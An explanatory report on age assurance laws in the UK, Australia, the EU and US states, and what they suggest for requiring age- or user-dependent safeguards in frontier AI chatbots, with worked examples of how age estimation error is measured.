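# Age assurance laws and what they show about requiring user-level safeguards in frontier AI

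## What age assurance and user-level safeguards are

Age assurance is any process a service uses to establish a person's age, their age range, or whether they are above a set age. Shopkeepers have long done it by checking ID cards. In the past few years, legislators in the United Kingdom, Australia, the European Union and several American states have made websites, social networks and app stores responsible for it. OpenAI now uses it to decide how ChatGPT should answer.

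Suppose two people, one aged 40 and the other 15, ask ChatGPT for help with a short story in which a character dies by suicide. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote that the model should help the adult, and that OpenAI would train it to avoid the subject with users under 18 "even in a creative writing setting". The requests can be identical, but the answers differ because OpenAI's system has classified one account as under 18. If it misclassifies a user, a novelist loses help with lawful work or a 15-year-old gets the adult answer. The classification also affects lower-stakes requests. In the under-18 version that OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced, a teenager who wants a quick homework answer may get guiding questions instead.

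The refusal in the first example is a user-level safeguard, a protection in an AI system that the company applies, tightens or relaxes according to a fact about the user. Many other safeguards apply to everyone, such as a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent. There is more law on age than on any other fact about users, but a company could also use identity, profession or purpose, and tell a pharmacist more about lethal doses than it tells an anonymous visitor. The question of whether to treat users differently is most pressing for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because the same model serves pharmacists, anonymous visitors and schoolchildren.

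### The kinds of check

ChatGPT uses all the main kinds of age assurance. A new user enters a date of birth, which is self-declaration, where the service takes the person's word. A model then predicts the user's age from how long the account has existed, when its owner is active and how usage changes over time, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). This is age inference, which uses information about the user other than a document or a bodily trait. An adult wrongly classified as a teenager can correct the error through an outside company, Persona, by taking a live selfie, uploading a government ID or, in some countries, doing both, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Judging age from the selfie is age estimation, which uses a physical or behavioural trait such as a face or voice. Reading it from the ID is age verification, which uses documents or official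 records.

In this arrangement, users mostly verify their age to leave the teen version. Ortutay (2026), in *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide*, reported that OpenAI does not routinely verify users' ages and places people based on an estimated or self-reported age.

Sources define these terms differently. ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the international standard for age assurance systems, counts the analysis of behaviour as estimation, including how a person uses email or social media. ChatGPT's predictor would largely count as estimation under this standard, which reserves "inference" for verified information that indirectly implies an age. Ma, Dumaru and colleagues (2026), in *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem*, instead use "inference" for signals that a service already holds, such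 as the age of an account. *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, lists "email-based age estimation", although an email address is not a physical or behavioural trait. Using "estimation" for faces, voices and gestures, and "inference" for account histories, email addresses and similar data, avoids most of the confusion.

Sources also disagree about whether self-declaration counts as age assurance. Ma and colleagues include it, but ISO recognises only verification, estimation and inference as methods. Ofcom lists self-declaration among the methods it does not consider capable of being highly effective. It puts debit cards on the same list because minors can hold them, but lists credit cards as acceptable.

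### Evidence, evaluation, claim, decision

Labels like these describe only one part of a check. Ma and colleagues reviewed 85 publications on age assurance for children, dating from 2020 to February 2026, and found the term "age verification" in 63 of them. Some used it to mean inspecting a document, others estimating age from a face with an algorithm, and others having the visitor tick a box. To make the checks comparable, the reviewers split each one into four parts: the evidence that a user supplies or a system observes, the component that evaluates it, the resulting claim about age, and the decision that someone makes based on that claim.

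Two ways of getting into a service for adults show why the split is useful.

| Part | ID card | Typed birth date |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A photo of the card and a selfie | Eight digits |
| Evaluation | A vendor checks that the card is genuine and current and that the face matches, then works out the age | Software works out the age |
| Claim | "Over 18" | "Over 18" |
| Decision | The service lets the user in | The service lets the user in |

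The bottom two rows are identical. A service that receives only the words "over 18" cannot tell whether the claim came from a passport office or a 12-year-old. Both kinds of evidence are common in the literature. Ma and colleagues found 28 publications in which documents support an over-or-under claim like this one, and 16 in which a self-reported age does. One Estonian study in their collection included both in a single purchase. Test buyers of alcohol encountered a tick-box when they entered the online shop, and the courier was supposed to ask for identification at the door.

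The claim leaves out most of what a legislator would want to know. The loss of privacy depends on the evidence. An ID card carries an identifier that remains in use after the transaction, a face is biometric data, and a typed date reveals very little. The likely mistakes depend on both the evidence and how it is evaluated. A face estimator has trouble with people close to the age limit, whereas a document check either matches or fails, and a typed date stops only people who answer truthfully. The harm from a mistake depends on the decision. A wrongful refusal may waste a minute at one website and block a lawful purchase at another.

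Ma and colleagues conclude that designers of a check should start with the decision to be made, then work out what claim it needs and what evidence could support that claim, and choose the technology last. This seems right, and it is a problem for any law that begins by naming a technology.

Their review also shows that research is thin on the most important questions. Of the 251 checks the reviewers extracted, 159 included all four parts, and the decision was the part most often missing. No publication evaluated a whole process from evidence to decision. None established how often a system is wrong about a 15-year-old, which the reviewers take to be the first thing a parent or regulator would ask. Concerns about rights and access appeared in 52 publications, concerns about privacy in 46, and concerns about accuracy, error and fairness in 25.

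These counts measure what researchers paid attention to, not the strength of the evidence. A language model did the first extraction, but two researchers then checked every entry between them and left 96.7% unchanged. Two limits of scope matter more. The search closed about two months after Australia's age limit for social media took effect, too early to include much research on the law's effects. The reviewers also excluded general identity checks on adults, such as those by banks, so their findings apply only indirectly to safeguards that depend on a user's profession or purpose.

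### Two errors and a missing answer

A false acceptance occurs when a service treats a minor as an adult or, more generally, accepts an ineligible user. The term applies whether the software misjudged the minor's face or the minor borrowed a parent's card. A false rejection occurs when a service treats an adult as a minor or, more generally, refuses an eligible user.

The international standard uses the term "false positive", which ISO defines as a positive result where the correct one is negative. This means the same as "false acceptance" when the test is for whether someone is an adult. But ChatGPT's predictor estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, so a false positive there is an adult wrongly placed in the teen version. "Acceptance" and "rejection" keep the same meaning in both cases.

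A check is inconclusive when it ends without classifying the user, for example because the camera finds no usable face, the card has expired, or the account is only a day old and offers nothing to infer from. In terms of the four parts, there is evidence and an evaluation but no claim, and the service still has to make a decision. It then applies its default protection, which is the treatment a user receives before the service has established the relevant fact.

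In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI said it would default to the under-18 version for anyone whose age it could not confidently determine, and let adults prove their age to get the adult version. ISO calls a system that fails towards a safe result "fail safe". This default falsely rejects every adult whose age the system is unsure of, until they prove it. A service that lets users through when it is unsure will falsely accept some minors instead. Which default is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and that varies a great deal with what the service withholds.

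### Access, features and what a model says

A law can make three quite different demands once a service has decided that a user is too young.

A law can require a service to shut out underage users. Australia does this for social media accounts. The British government plans to make chatbots that simulate romantic or sexual relationships enforce a minimum age of 18, according to *UK announces social media ban and broader online restrictions* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

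A law can let the user keep using a service but require the service to remove a feature. The same British plan would restrict similar intimate functions for under-18s on every other chatbot, whatever its main purpose. A 16-year-old could keep using a general assistant for schoolwork and lose only the simulated romance.

It can also require the system to talk differently. OpenAI's rules, which the company wrote itself, show what that involves. The Under-18 Principles in OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) tell the model to take extra care with users aged 13 to 17 on subjects such as self-harm, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The 2026 teen version adds that OpenAI does not want the model to use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings.

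The differences matter for enforcement. An inspector can check whether a 15-year-old can open an account by trying to open one. A feature with a switch, such as the memory function that parents can turn off in ChatGPT, is nearly as easy to test. Conversation is much harder to test because a model may behave well in 99 exchanges and badly in the hundredth, so the inspector has to sample many conversations and estimate how often the model behaves badly. OpenAI itself describes its principles as intended behaviour, which is weaker than a guarantee.

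With chatbots, the second and third demands also overlap. Romance on a general assistant is something the model can write, and there may be no separate feature to remove. Altman spoke of training ChatGPT not to write it. A rule that appears to require removing a feature can therefore be a rule about model behaviour, which is difficult to test.

A false rejection, in which an adult is taken for a child, tends to do less harm when a safeguard limits how a service behaves than when it limits access. A social network may close the adult's account, while ChatGPT, according to OpenAI, leaves it open with extra limits on sensitive content. Most experience with age assurance, however, comes from controlling access. Among the publications that Ma and colleagues reviewed, access to digital services was the most common purpose both for checks against an age limit and for estimates of age.

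### Whom the main laws cover

In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act of 2023 covers services that carry pornography, as well as search engines and services for user-made content that children are likely to use. According to Ofcom, the duties began on January 17, 2025 for sites that publish their own pornography, and the wider child-protection duties began on July 25, 2025. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, point out that the act applies to any service that people can use from the UK, wherever its owner is based. A second British rule, announced on December 7 in DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026), will raise the age for social media accounts to 16 from May 2027. Self (2026), in *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027*, gives the exact date as May 26 and names YouTube, X and Facebook among the platforms that the government expects to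 cover. Ofcom had already examined how well checks can work at that age in its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026).

Since December 10, 2025, Australian law has required "age-restricted" social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, according to *Key steps on the journey to a social media minimum age*, a page from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. Platforms do not have to verify every Australian's age. eSafety's *New regulatory guidance released to support social media industry* recommends layering different measures and giving users a way to have mistakes reviewed.

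The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires online platforms accessible to minors to protect them proportionately, but it does not impose a general duty to check ages. Lueks and colleagues describe age assurance under the act as recommended, perhaps politically expected, but not obligatory. Member states can set stricter rules. Germany has required age checks for pornography and comparable content since 2002.

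American states have placed duties on different kinds of companies. Ma and colleagues cite a Texas statute that requires app stores to verify age and obtain parental consent, and a California statute that will require operating system providers to pass on a user's age bracket by 2027.

Together these laws are the largest body of experience with legal duties that depend on a fact about the user. Some of that experience may apply directly for a legislature that wants to require user-level safeguards in frontier AI, since a chatbot that treats minors differently also needs an age check. It is less clear how much applies as the safeguards move further from age. Almost everyone has an officially recorded date of birth, but only some professions keep a register, and no authority certifies what a person means to do with an answer.

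## How laws state the result they require

Legislators can write a duty about users' ages in three main ways. An outcome standard states the result and leaves the method to the company. A technology rule names the method, such as inspecting a government ID, and a company that uses it complies even if some teenagers get through. A duty to try requires a suitable effort, and a company that makes one does not breach the duty merely because the effort sometimes fails.

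Suppose a 15-year-old gets onto a pornography site with an older brother's driving licence. Under a technology rule, the site only has to show that it checked the licence. Under a duty to try, it has to show that it took sensible precautions against borrowed licences. Under an outcome standard, compliance depends on how often children get in, so one case proves little.

Most statutes mix these approaches, and their adjectives can mislead readers. For example, "reasonable" has quite different meanings in the Australian and Texan laws.

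### "Highly effective" in the United Kingdom

British law comes close to setting a pure outcome standard for sites that publish their own pornography. According to Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties*, these sites must ensure that children are "not normally able to encounter" their pornography. But Parliament also limited the methods they can use to age verification, age estimation or both.

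For services that carry user-made content, section 12 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires "proportionate systems and processes" designed to keep children from the most harmful material, such as pornography and content that promotes suicide. A service must verify or estimate users' ages unless its terms ban such material for all users. A compulsory check must be "highly effective at correctly determining whether or not" a user is a child. That requirement does not include the word "proportionate", which suggests that a small company cannot use its size to excuse a weak check.

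Parliament left Ofcom to explain what "highly effective" means in practice. Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance* (2025) sets out four criteria, and a company's process should meet all of them:

- It is technically accurate if it determines ages correctly under laboratory conditions.
- It is robust if it also does so in actual use, where the light may be poor and a child may upload somebody else's ID.
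- It is reliable if it gives the same or similar results for the same evidence, and the evidence is trustworthy.
- It is fair if it avoids or minimises bias and discriminatory outcomes.

Ofcom gives practical steps for each criterion. For accuracy, a company that estimates ages should set a cut-off above the legal age, called a challenge age, and send anyone who seems younger than the cut-off to a second check. In Ofcom's example, an estimator may misjudge a 17-year-old by seven years and so could take them for 24, which is why Ofcom puts the cut-off at 25. For robustness, a company that relies on a phone number or credit card should confirm that it belongs to the user, perhaps with a one-time passcode. For reliability, a company should keep monitoring its model, which can get worse as its users come to differ from the people in its training data. For fairness, a company should compare error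 rates across groups, such as by race and sex.

Ofcom sets no pass mark for age checks. It names suitable metrics, including the rate at which a method wrongly passes children, but tells companies only that they should be satisfied with the results. Its list of acceptable methods is open-ended, and a company that picks one still has to show that its whole process works. Certification by an outside body may help as evidence, but it is not conclusive. The same face estimator could therefore comply on one site and fail on another that set its challenge age too low.

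### "Reasonable steps" in Australia

The Australian law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps", which creates a duty to try. The regulator, eSafety, explained in its compliance update *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) that what is reasonable depends on context and that it looks at all of a platform's steps together. If a case goes to court, the judges decide whether the steps were reasonable, considering the platform's service, technical feasibility and the surrounding regulation.

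On this reading, results are only indirect evidence of compliance. Platforms had removed or restricted millions of accounts by the time of the update, but eSafety warned against inferring compliance from these figures because a platform's systems and processes matter more. eSafety also wrote that it needed further evidence to establish a breach, even though a substantial proportion of under-16s still had accounts.

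eSafety was worried about faults in platforms' processes. Some platforms let under-16s repeat the same age check until they passed. Some also encouraged users who had said they were under 16 to try a check that might classify them as older. A court may soon have to decide whether faults like these make a platform's efforts unreasonable. *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report from October that the government planned to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube.

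### Proportionate protection in the European Union

Article 28 of the Digital Services Act requires "appropriate and proportionate measures" for the privacy, safety and security of minors. The European Commission detailed these measures in guidelines in July 2025. The guidelines are not binding but will serve as a "reference" for judging whether platforms comply, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants to push online platforms to adapt their interface*.

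The Commission recommends age assurance if it is accurate, reliable, robust, non-intrusive and non-discriminatory, according to its announcement, *Commission publishes guidelines*. All of these qualities except "non-intrusive" closely match Ofcom's criteria. Ofcom leaves intrusiveness mainly to data protection law. For pornography and other adult content, the Commission goes further and specifically recommends age verification, as the law firm Taylor Wessing's *European Commission guidelines on protection of minors under the Digital Services Act* (2025) notes.

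Before choosing a method, a platform has to consider whether it needs an age check at all. The case for a check is weaker if less far-reaching measures would protect minors. The children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation's *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that the Commission does not assume a rough age estimate is less intrusive than a precise one, because a less accurate method may process more personal data.

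Stalla-Bourdillon (2025) argued in *The Commission's approach to age assurance* that the Commission's guidelines overstate how proportionate age verification and estimation are, and sideline key data protection concerns. If this is right, a platform could follow the Commission's recommendations and a court could still find its age checks disproportionate.

### "Reasonable" methods in Texas

The Texas law covers websites on which more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. These sites must use "reasonable age verification methods" to verify that a visitor is 18 or older, according to Public.Law's *Tex. Civ. Practice & Remedies Code Section 129B.002* (2023). The next section of the code lists the methods that count as reasonable, although the wording of the duty itself resembles Australia's. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1181* requires a site to have the visitor provide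 digital identification or use a commercial system, which can check government-issued ID or use "a commercially reasonable method that relies on public or private transactional data".

This is mostly a technology rule. The phrase about transactional data leaves some room for judgement, but a face scan does not seem to fit the list, however accurate it is. An ID check qualifies, and the list does not require measuring how many teenagers get past it with a borrowed card.

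The duty was written for websites that publish pornography. In 2025 the legislature extended it to a different sort of product, applications for creating sexual material harmful to minors, as the amended text in Counsel Stack's *Texas § 129B.002* (2023) shows. The amending act, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 581*, kept the same kinds of method.

### Two imaginary checks

Two invented checks illustrate the practical differences. The lenient check never passes a 12-year-old but passes one 17-year-old in ten. The strict check stops nearly all minors but rejects a quarter of adults. For the Australian law, which sets the limit at 16, the lenient check instead passes one 15-year-old in ten, and the strict check rejects a quarter of people aged 16 or over.

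No court has ruled on checks like these. The table gives the most natural reading of each wording.

| Wording | Would it allow the lenient check? | Would it allow the strict check? |
|---|---|---|
| UK: "highly effective" | Probably not alone, perhaps with a second check | Doubtful on the words, though Ofcom sets no limit |
| Australia: "reasonable steps" | Possibly, if the platform's other steps are good | Probably, if users can get mistakes corrected |
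| EU: proportionate, with five qualities | Unlikely for pornography, perhaps for milder risks | Hard to justify |
| Texas: listed methods | Yes, if the method is on the list | Yes, if the method is on the list |

In Britain, the lenient check would fail section 12 even if it stopped every 12-year-old, because the section protects children "of any age". A pornography publisher might have a slightly better case under the other British wording, arguing that a 17-year-old who fails nine times in ten is "not normally able" to get in. That argument is stronger if the check always passes the same tenth of 17-year-olds, perhaps those who look oldest, because the others gain nothing by trying again. If instead every 17-year-old has a one-in-ten chance at each attempt, more than half will get in by the seventh. A check with such random results would fail Ofcom's reliability criterion, and in Australia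 eSafety has already criticised unlimited retries.

It is harder to say whether the strict check meets the British wording. The check classes a quarter of adults as children, so, read literally, it does not correctly determine "whether or not" those users are children. But the purpose of the duty is to prevent children from being exposed to harm, and turning adults away does not expose any child. Ofcom warns that a process that is hard to use might unduly keep adults from legal content, but it lists ease of use as a principle to consider, separate from the four criteria that a company should fulfil. The fairness criterion would do little to help the rejected adults unless they came disproportionately from one ethnic group.

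European law gives adults who are wrongly rejected the most protection, because proportionality requires a platform to weigh the burden on everyone affected. The Australian duty covers them mainly through eSafety's guidance on reviewing mistakes. In Texas, a check's accuracy hardly matters, because the law lists the methods it accepts. The list includes a strict ID check that rejects adults whose cards have expired, but not a face scan with the same error rates.

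A company can often avoid choosing between the two, for example by using the strict check first and letting rejected adults prove their age in another way. Ofcom insists on judging the whole process, and eSafety on judging all the steps together, so both allow such combinations.

### Users of unknown age

Even a precise standard for checks does not settle how a service should treat people it has not checked or whose check was inconclusive. Every age law sets a default for these people, whether or not its drafters intended to.

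In Britain, pornography services must keep visitors out by default. *The Safety Net* (2026), from the law firm Bristows, explains that the check must be at the point of entry, so that visitors see no pornographic content before passing it. Ofcom likewise expects access controls to block anyone the service has not identified as an adult, so an adult whose camera fails during the check is blocked just as a child would be.

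New York, by contrast, lets a social media platform presume that a user is an adult if every age assurance method it offers is inconclusive and it has no other actual knowledge that the user is a minor, according to *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice*, a commentary by the Knight-Georgetown Institute. The presumption is part of the state's rules under the SAFE for Kids Act, which restrict personalised feeds and late-night notifications for minors. The institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts it among the ways New York balances protecting minors against access and privacy.

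How much the rule for inconclusive checks matters depends on how often they occur. Suppose a million people take a check, a tenth of them are minors, and it is inconclusive for 5% of each group. Keeping out everyone with an inconclusive result excludes 45,000 adults, while presuming they are all adults admits 5,000 minors. For pornography, a legislature may well accept excluding the adults. For a personalised feed, admitting the minors looks more tolerable, at least if the inconclusive results are accidental. A 15-year-old who learned of the presumption could try to spoil every check deliberately, so New York's default depends heavily on its separate requirements for detecting circumvention.

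A 2026 settlement between Meta and a group of American states, which a court put into effect as a judgment, protects users whom Meta has not yet assessed. This is compatible with New York's presumption of adulthood, which begins only after every available method has failed to give an answer. A law could sensibly combine the two rules by protecting users until the service has tried to establish their age and presuming they are adults if honest attempts fail.

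In Australia, a user whose age has raised no suspicion can keep an account by default, mainly because the statute leaves platforms free not to verify everyone. In eSafety's early survey of parents whose children still had accounts, the most common explanation was that the platform had not yet asked the child to verify their age.

The default also affects which methods are usable. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) rules out age inference where a service must keep children out, because the service can infer an age only after the child has signed up and used it for some time. This objection is much weaker when new users get a restricted version of the service during that time, as with OpenAI's default for users whose age is unclear, but a pornography site has no useful restricted version to offer.

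### The case for open wording, and against it

The best argument for an outcome standard is that methods change faster than statutes. Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, the British privacy regulator, call their shared approach "flexible" and "tech-neutral", according to PC Gamer's *UK regulators explain what highly effective age assurance for the Online Safety*. They will accept any technology that is highly effective, necessary, proportionate to the risks and lawful in its use of data.

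Britain's planned age limit of 16 for social media shows the advantage. A credit card is good evidence that its holder is at least 18, but Ofcom points out that credit card checks will not work for 16- and 17-year-olds. Parliament would have to rewrite a statute that named credit cards, but it can keep the phrase "highly effective" and let Ofcom revise its list of methods. In Texas, a company with an accurate new face estimator would probably have to persuade the legislature to add it to the law.

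The main argument against open wording is that companies cannot know in advance whether they comply. In July 2026, a year after child protection duties began to apply, Ofcom told services using age inference to meet those duties that they must either switch to a listed method or prove with "reliable and compelling evidence" that theirs was highly effective. At the same time, it opened an investigation into whether one platform's checks were good enough, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. Because there is no published pass mark, these companies have to guess how much evidence will satisfy the regulator.

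Defenders of open wording can reply that regulators reduce the uncertainty over time, which is a partial answer. Ofcom published its list of acceptable methods before the wider duties began, so a company that departed from it knew it was taking a risk. In Australia, three lawyers, Gascoyne, Sivell and Grassi (2026), write in *Social media minimum age restrictions* that amended rules and eSafety's compliance update gave companies "considerably more to work with" than they had at the start. But this material came more than three months after the duty took effect, and eSafety says that the courts will have the final word.

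Detailed rules also leave some guesswork. New York's rules name no technology but set out a detailed framework for judging methods, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026). They include numerical limits on some errors, which a company can test its method against. Yet NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, objects that the rules cover a platform only when users spend 20% of their time there on "addictive" feeds, and says no platform can measure that share in advance. NetChoice has an interest in weaker rules, but its example is fair, because a company can know how accurate its check must be and still be unsure whether it needs one.

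The case for leaving the method open seems stronger than the case for leaving the required performance open. New technology is a good reason to avoid naming face scans or ID cards in a statute, but a much weaker reason for a regulator not to state the error rate it will tolerate, because the regulator can revise that rate as methods improve.

Uncertainty also hurts users, because a company that faces penalties for admitting minors but none for rejecting adults will tend to protect itself with a stricter check. The Knight-Georgetown Institute makes a similar complaint about New York, which sets an accuracy standard for false acceptances but requires companies only to measure false rejections and offer an appeal. The institute recommends that future rules set standards for both.

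## How error in age estimation is measured

A regulator that wants to limit false acceptances or false rejections has to decide how to measure them. Companies that sell age estimation often advertise the mean absolute error, which is the average gap in years between estimated and true age. It shows reasonably well how accurately software estimates ages, but it is a poor guide to how many minors get past the software.

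### The four measures

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs public tests of software that estimates age from faces. Three of the measures below follow the definitions in NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), which uses the terms "false positive" and "false negative" for the two kinds of error.

- Mean absolute error = the sum of |estimated age − true age| over everyone tested ÷ the number of people tested
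- False acceptance rate at age *a*, for ages below the legal limit = people aged *a* whose estimate is at or above the cut-off ÷ people aged *a* tested
- False rejection rate at age *a*, for ages at or above the legal limit = people aged *a* whose estimate is below the cut-off ÷ people aged *a* tested
- Inconclusive rate = checks that end without classifying the user ÷ checks started

The cut-off can be the legal age or a higher challenge age. NIST counts an adult sent to a second check as a false negative, but the service falsely rejects that adult only if they also fail the second check.

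The inconclusive rate matters because software can improve its other figures by declining to classify difficult faces. Suppose 1,000 users aged 17 take a check and 20 pass, a false acceptance rate of 2%. A new version gives no answer for the 100 hardest faces, which include 15 of those 20. Five of the remaining 900 now pass, so the rate among classified users falls to 0.6%. But if the service admits anyone with an inconclusive result, 105 of the 1,000 get in. NIST counts failures to process a photo, and its specification for the test, Hanaoka, Ngan and Grother's *Age Estimation And Verification (AEV) Application Programming Interface (API)* (2023), states that NIST may penalise software that processes only certain images.

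### Why one average is not enough

Two estimators can have the same mean absolute error of 2.5 years but let different shares of 17-year-olds past a cut-off of 25. If the first is wrong by exactly 2.5 years every time, it never estimates a 17-year-old's age as more than 19.5, so none of them pass. If the second is exactly right for three-quarters of people and ten years too high for the rest, a quarter of 17-year-olds pass because it estimates their age as 27.

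Hanaoka and colleagues call mean absolute error "not an appropriate metric" for deciding whether someone is above an age limit, because it does not show how many estimates are far too high. For example, in their August 2025 update to the NIST results, an algorithm from Innovatrics had a smaller mean absolute error than one from Idemia but passed twice as many 17-year-olds at a cut-off of 25.

The mean absolute error is also an average, not a limit. Lueks and colleagues write that with a mean absolute error of three to five years, a typical 17-year-old might be classified as over 20, or as 13 or 14, "in worst case scenarios", but errors of that size are ordinary. If errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about 42% of estimates miss by more than the average, and the worst cases miss by much more.

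### A worked example

The numbers in this example do not describe any real product. The example assumes that an estimator has a mean absolute error of 2.5 years at every age and that its errors are normally distributed with no bias, so its estimates are too high as often as they are too low.

The first step is to find the standard deviation, which describes how widely the errors spread. If the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero, it equals the mean absolute error times √(π/2). For a mean absolute error of 2.5 years, that is 2.5 × 1.253, or about 3.13 years.

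With a cut-off of 18, someone who is exactly 17 passes if the estimate is at least one year too high. One year is 0.32 standard deviations (1 ÷ 3.13), so if errors are normally distributed, about 37% of people who are exactly 17 would pass.

With a challenge age of 25, the estimate has to be at least eight years too high for a 17-year-old to pass. An error that large is 2.55 standard deviations and happens about 0.5% of the time.

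The burden of a second check falls on young adults. A 22-year-old avoids it only if the estimate is at least three years (0.96 standard deviations) too high, so 83% of 22-year-olds have to prove their age in another way.

The same steps give the results for other ages:

| Exact age | Estimated as 18 or over | Estimated as 25 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10% | 0.02% |
| 16 | 26% | 0.2% |
| 17 | 37% | 0.5% |
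| 18 | 50% | 1.3% |
| 22 | 90% | 17% |
| 25 | 99% | 50% |
| 30 | Over 99.9% | 94% |

Exact ages matter because people round their age down, so someone a day short of 18 is still called 17. If birthdays are spread evenly through the year, about 44% of all 17-year-olds would pass a cut-off of 18, and about 0.9% would pass a cut-off of 25.

An average over all adults also doesn't show which adults a challenge age affects most. If every age from 18 to 71 is equally common among users, only about 13% of adults need a second check at a challenge age of 25, but that group includes nearly everyone who has just turned 18 and hardly anyone over 35.

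A company can turn away fewer adults without admitting more minors if its software also measures how uncertain each estimate is. It can then require a wide margin above 18 for a blurred face and a narrower one for a clear face. *JAM* (2024), a paper on an age estimation model, reports a test in which using the model's confidence instead of a fixed cut-off of 25 reduced false acceptances from 0.7% to 0.1%, while the share of adults who passed stayed at 81%.

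### Bias and fat tails

The example assumed no bias. Suppose instead that the estimator overestimates the ages of 17-year-olds by two years on average, with the same spread of errors around that average. An estimate then has to be only six years above the average to reach 25, and 2.8% of 17-year-olds pass, about five times as many as before. If the estimator underestimates their ages by two years on average, only 0.07% pass. The mean absolute error for 17-year-olds is 3.0 years in both cases, but the first estimator passes about 40 times as many of them as the second.

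Age estimation systems commonly seem to overestimate young people's ages. Athar, Koner and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems*, tested a system built for India's national identity programme on seven sets of photos. It overestimated the ages of people under 20 and underestimated those of people over 60 in every set. The average overestimate for the younger group ranged from 0.3 years on the programme's own photos to 5.8 years on photos of celebrities.

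A distribution has fat tails if very large errors are more common than a normal curve predicts. Suppose one face in ten is difficult to estimate, with errors that have a standard deviation of eight years, while the standard deviation for the other nine is 2.6 years. The overall mean absolute error is still 2.5 years. Of those aged exactly 17, 36% pass at a cut-off of 18, almost the same as before, but 1.7% pass at a cut-off of 25, three times as many as before. Fat tails matter more at a high challenge age because only a large error lets a minor pass.

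Published figures give some sign that very large errors are more common than a normal distribution would predict. If errors are unbiased and normally distributed, the median absolute error is about 85% of the mean absolute error. A few very large errors lower that percentage because they raise the mean much more than the median. It was below 80% for several of the algorithms NIST tested. In the worst cases that Athar and colleagues show, estimates are wrong by decades, and one 16-year-old was estimated to be 75, although they attribute some of these cases to mislabelled photos or faulty face detection.

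### The ages in the test sample

Errors are most common near the legal age because a small misjudgement there can put someone on the wrong side of it. In the worked example, with a cut-off of 18, the estimator passes 37% of people aged exactly 17 but only 0.5% of 10-year-olds.

A tester can therefore get almost any overall accuracy figure by choosing whom to test. The estimator in the example classifies 99.7% of people correctly when the test group is half 10-year-olds and half 30-year-olds, but only 63% when it is half 17-year-olds and half 19-year-olds. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 99.7% figure to a website whose underage visitors are mostly 16 and 17.

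Reporting a false acceptance rate for minors only solves part of the problem, because that rate depends on how many of the minors are close to 18. Hanaoka and colleagues suggest weighting the rate at each age by the share of the population who are that age and by how likely they are to try to get in:

Weighted rate = sum of (population share × likelihood of trying × false acceptance rate) ÷ sum of (population share × likelihood of trying)

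As an illustration, Hanaoka and colleagues assume that 60% of 17-year-olds would try to gain access but only 1.1% of 13-year-olds. Applying this assumption to the worked example, with equal numbers of people aged exactly 14, 15, 16 and 17 and a cut-off of 18, gives a weighted rate of 32%, compared with 23% for a simple average over the four ages. They call the assumption ad hoc and expect analysts to replace it with local evidence, which seems right, since a gambling site and a video platform attract different teenagers.

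Vendors' claims show why the choice of ages matters. The American company ROC (2024) announced that it had the lowest mean absolute error in NIST's test for people aged 18 to 24, at 2.3 years on police mugshots. The claim was accurate but covered only adults. On a different set of photos, from immigration offices, the same algorithm passed about 10% of 17-year-olds at a cut-off of 25, roughly twice a competitor's rate. ROC (2026) later advertised that it ranked first in mean absolute error for ages 13 to 16. Those ages are more relevant to child safety, but the average still does not show how many teenagers would pass as 18.

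The same problem can hurt eligible users. The Indian system had a mean absolute error of 2.9 years overall, but with a simple cut-off at the pension age of 60, it wrongly classed 21% of older people as too young. Athar and colleagues recommend reporting error rates at the relevant age limit and the exact decision rule. A law could reasonably require both, with error rates broken down by year of age.

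### Second checks and retries

A service rarely relies on one estimate, so the error rates of the whole process can differ greatly from those of the individual checks. Suppose two checks each pass 5% of 17-year-olds and reject 10% of adults, and their errors are independent, so a person misjudged by one is no more likely to be misjudged by the other.

| Rule | 17-year-olds who pass | Adults the service rejects |
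|---|---|---|
| One check only | 5% | 10% |
| Users must pass both | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% |
| Passing either is enough | 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75% | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% |

A challenge age normally works by the last rule, because someone who fails the face check can still get in with an ID. Suppose the ID check in the worked example wrongly passes 2% of the 17-year-olds who reach it, perhaps because they have borrowed a card. The face check passes 0.5% of 17-year-olds and the ID check passes 2% of the rest, so about 2.5% get in. Raising the challenge age from 25 to 28 almost eliminates false acceptances by the face check, but the total only falls to 2.0%. Improving the ID check would be more useful. The ID check also determines how many adults the service rejects. In the example, 83% of 22-year-olds reach it, and if 5% of those cannot pass, the service rejects about 4% of all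 22-year-olds.

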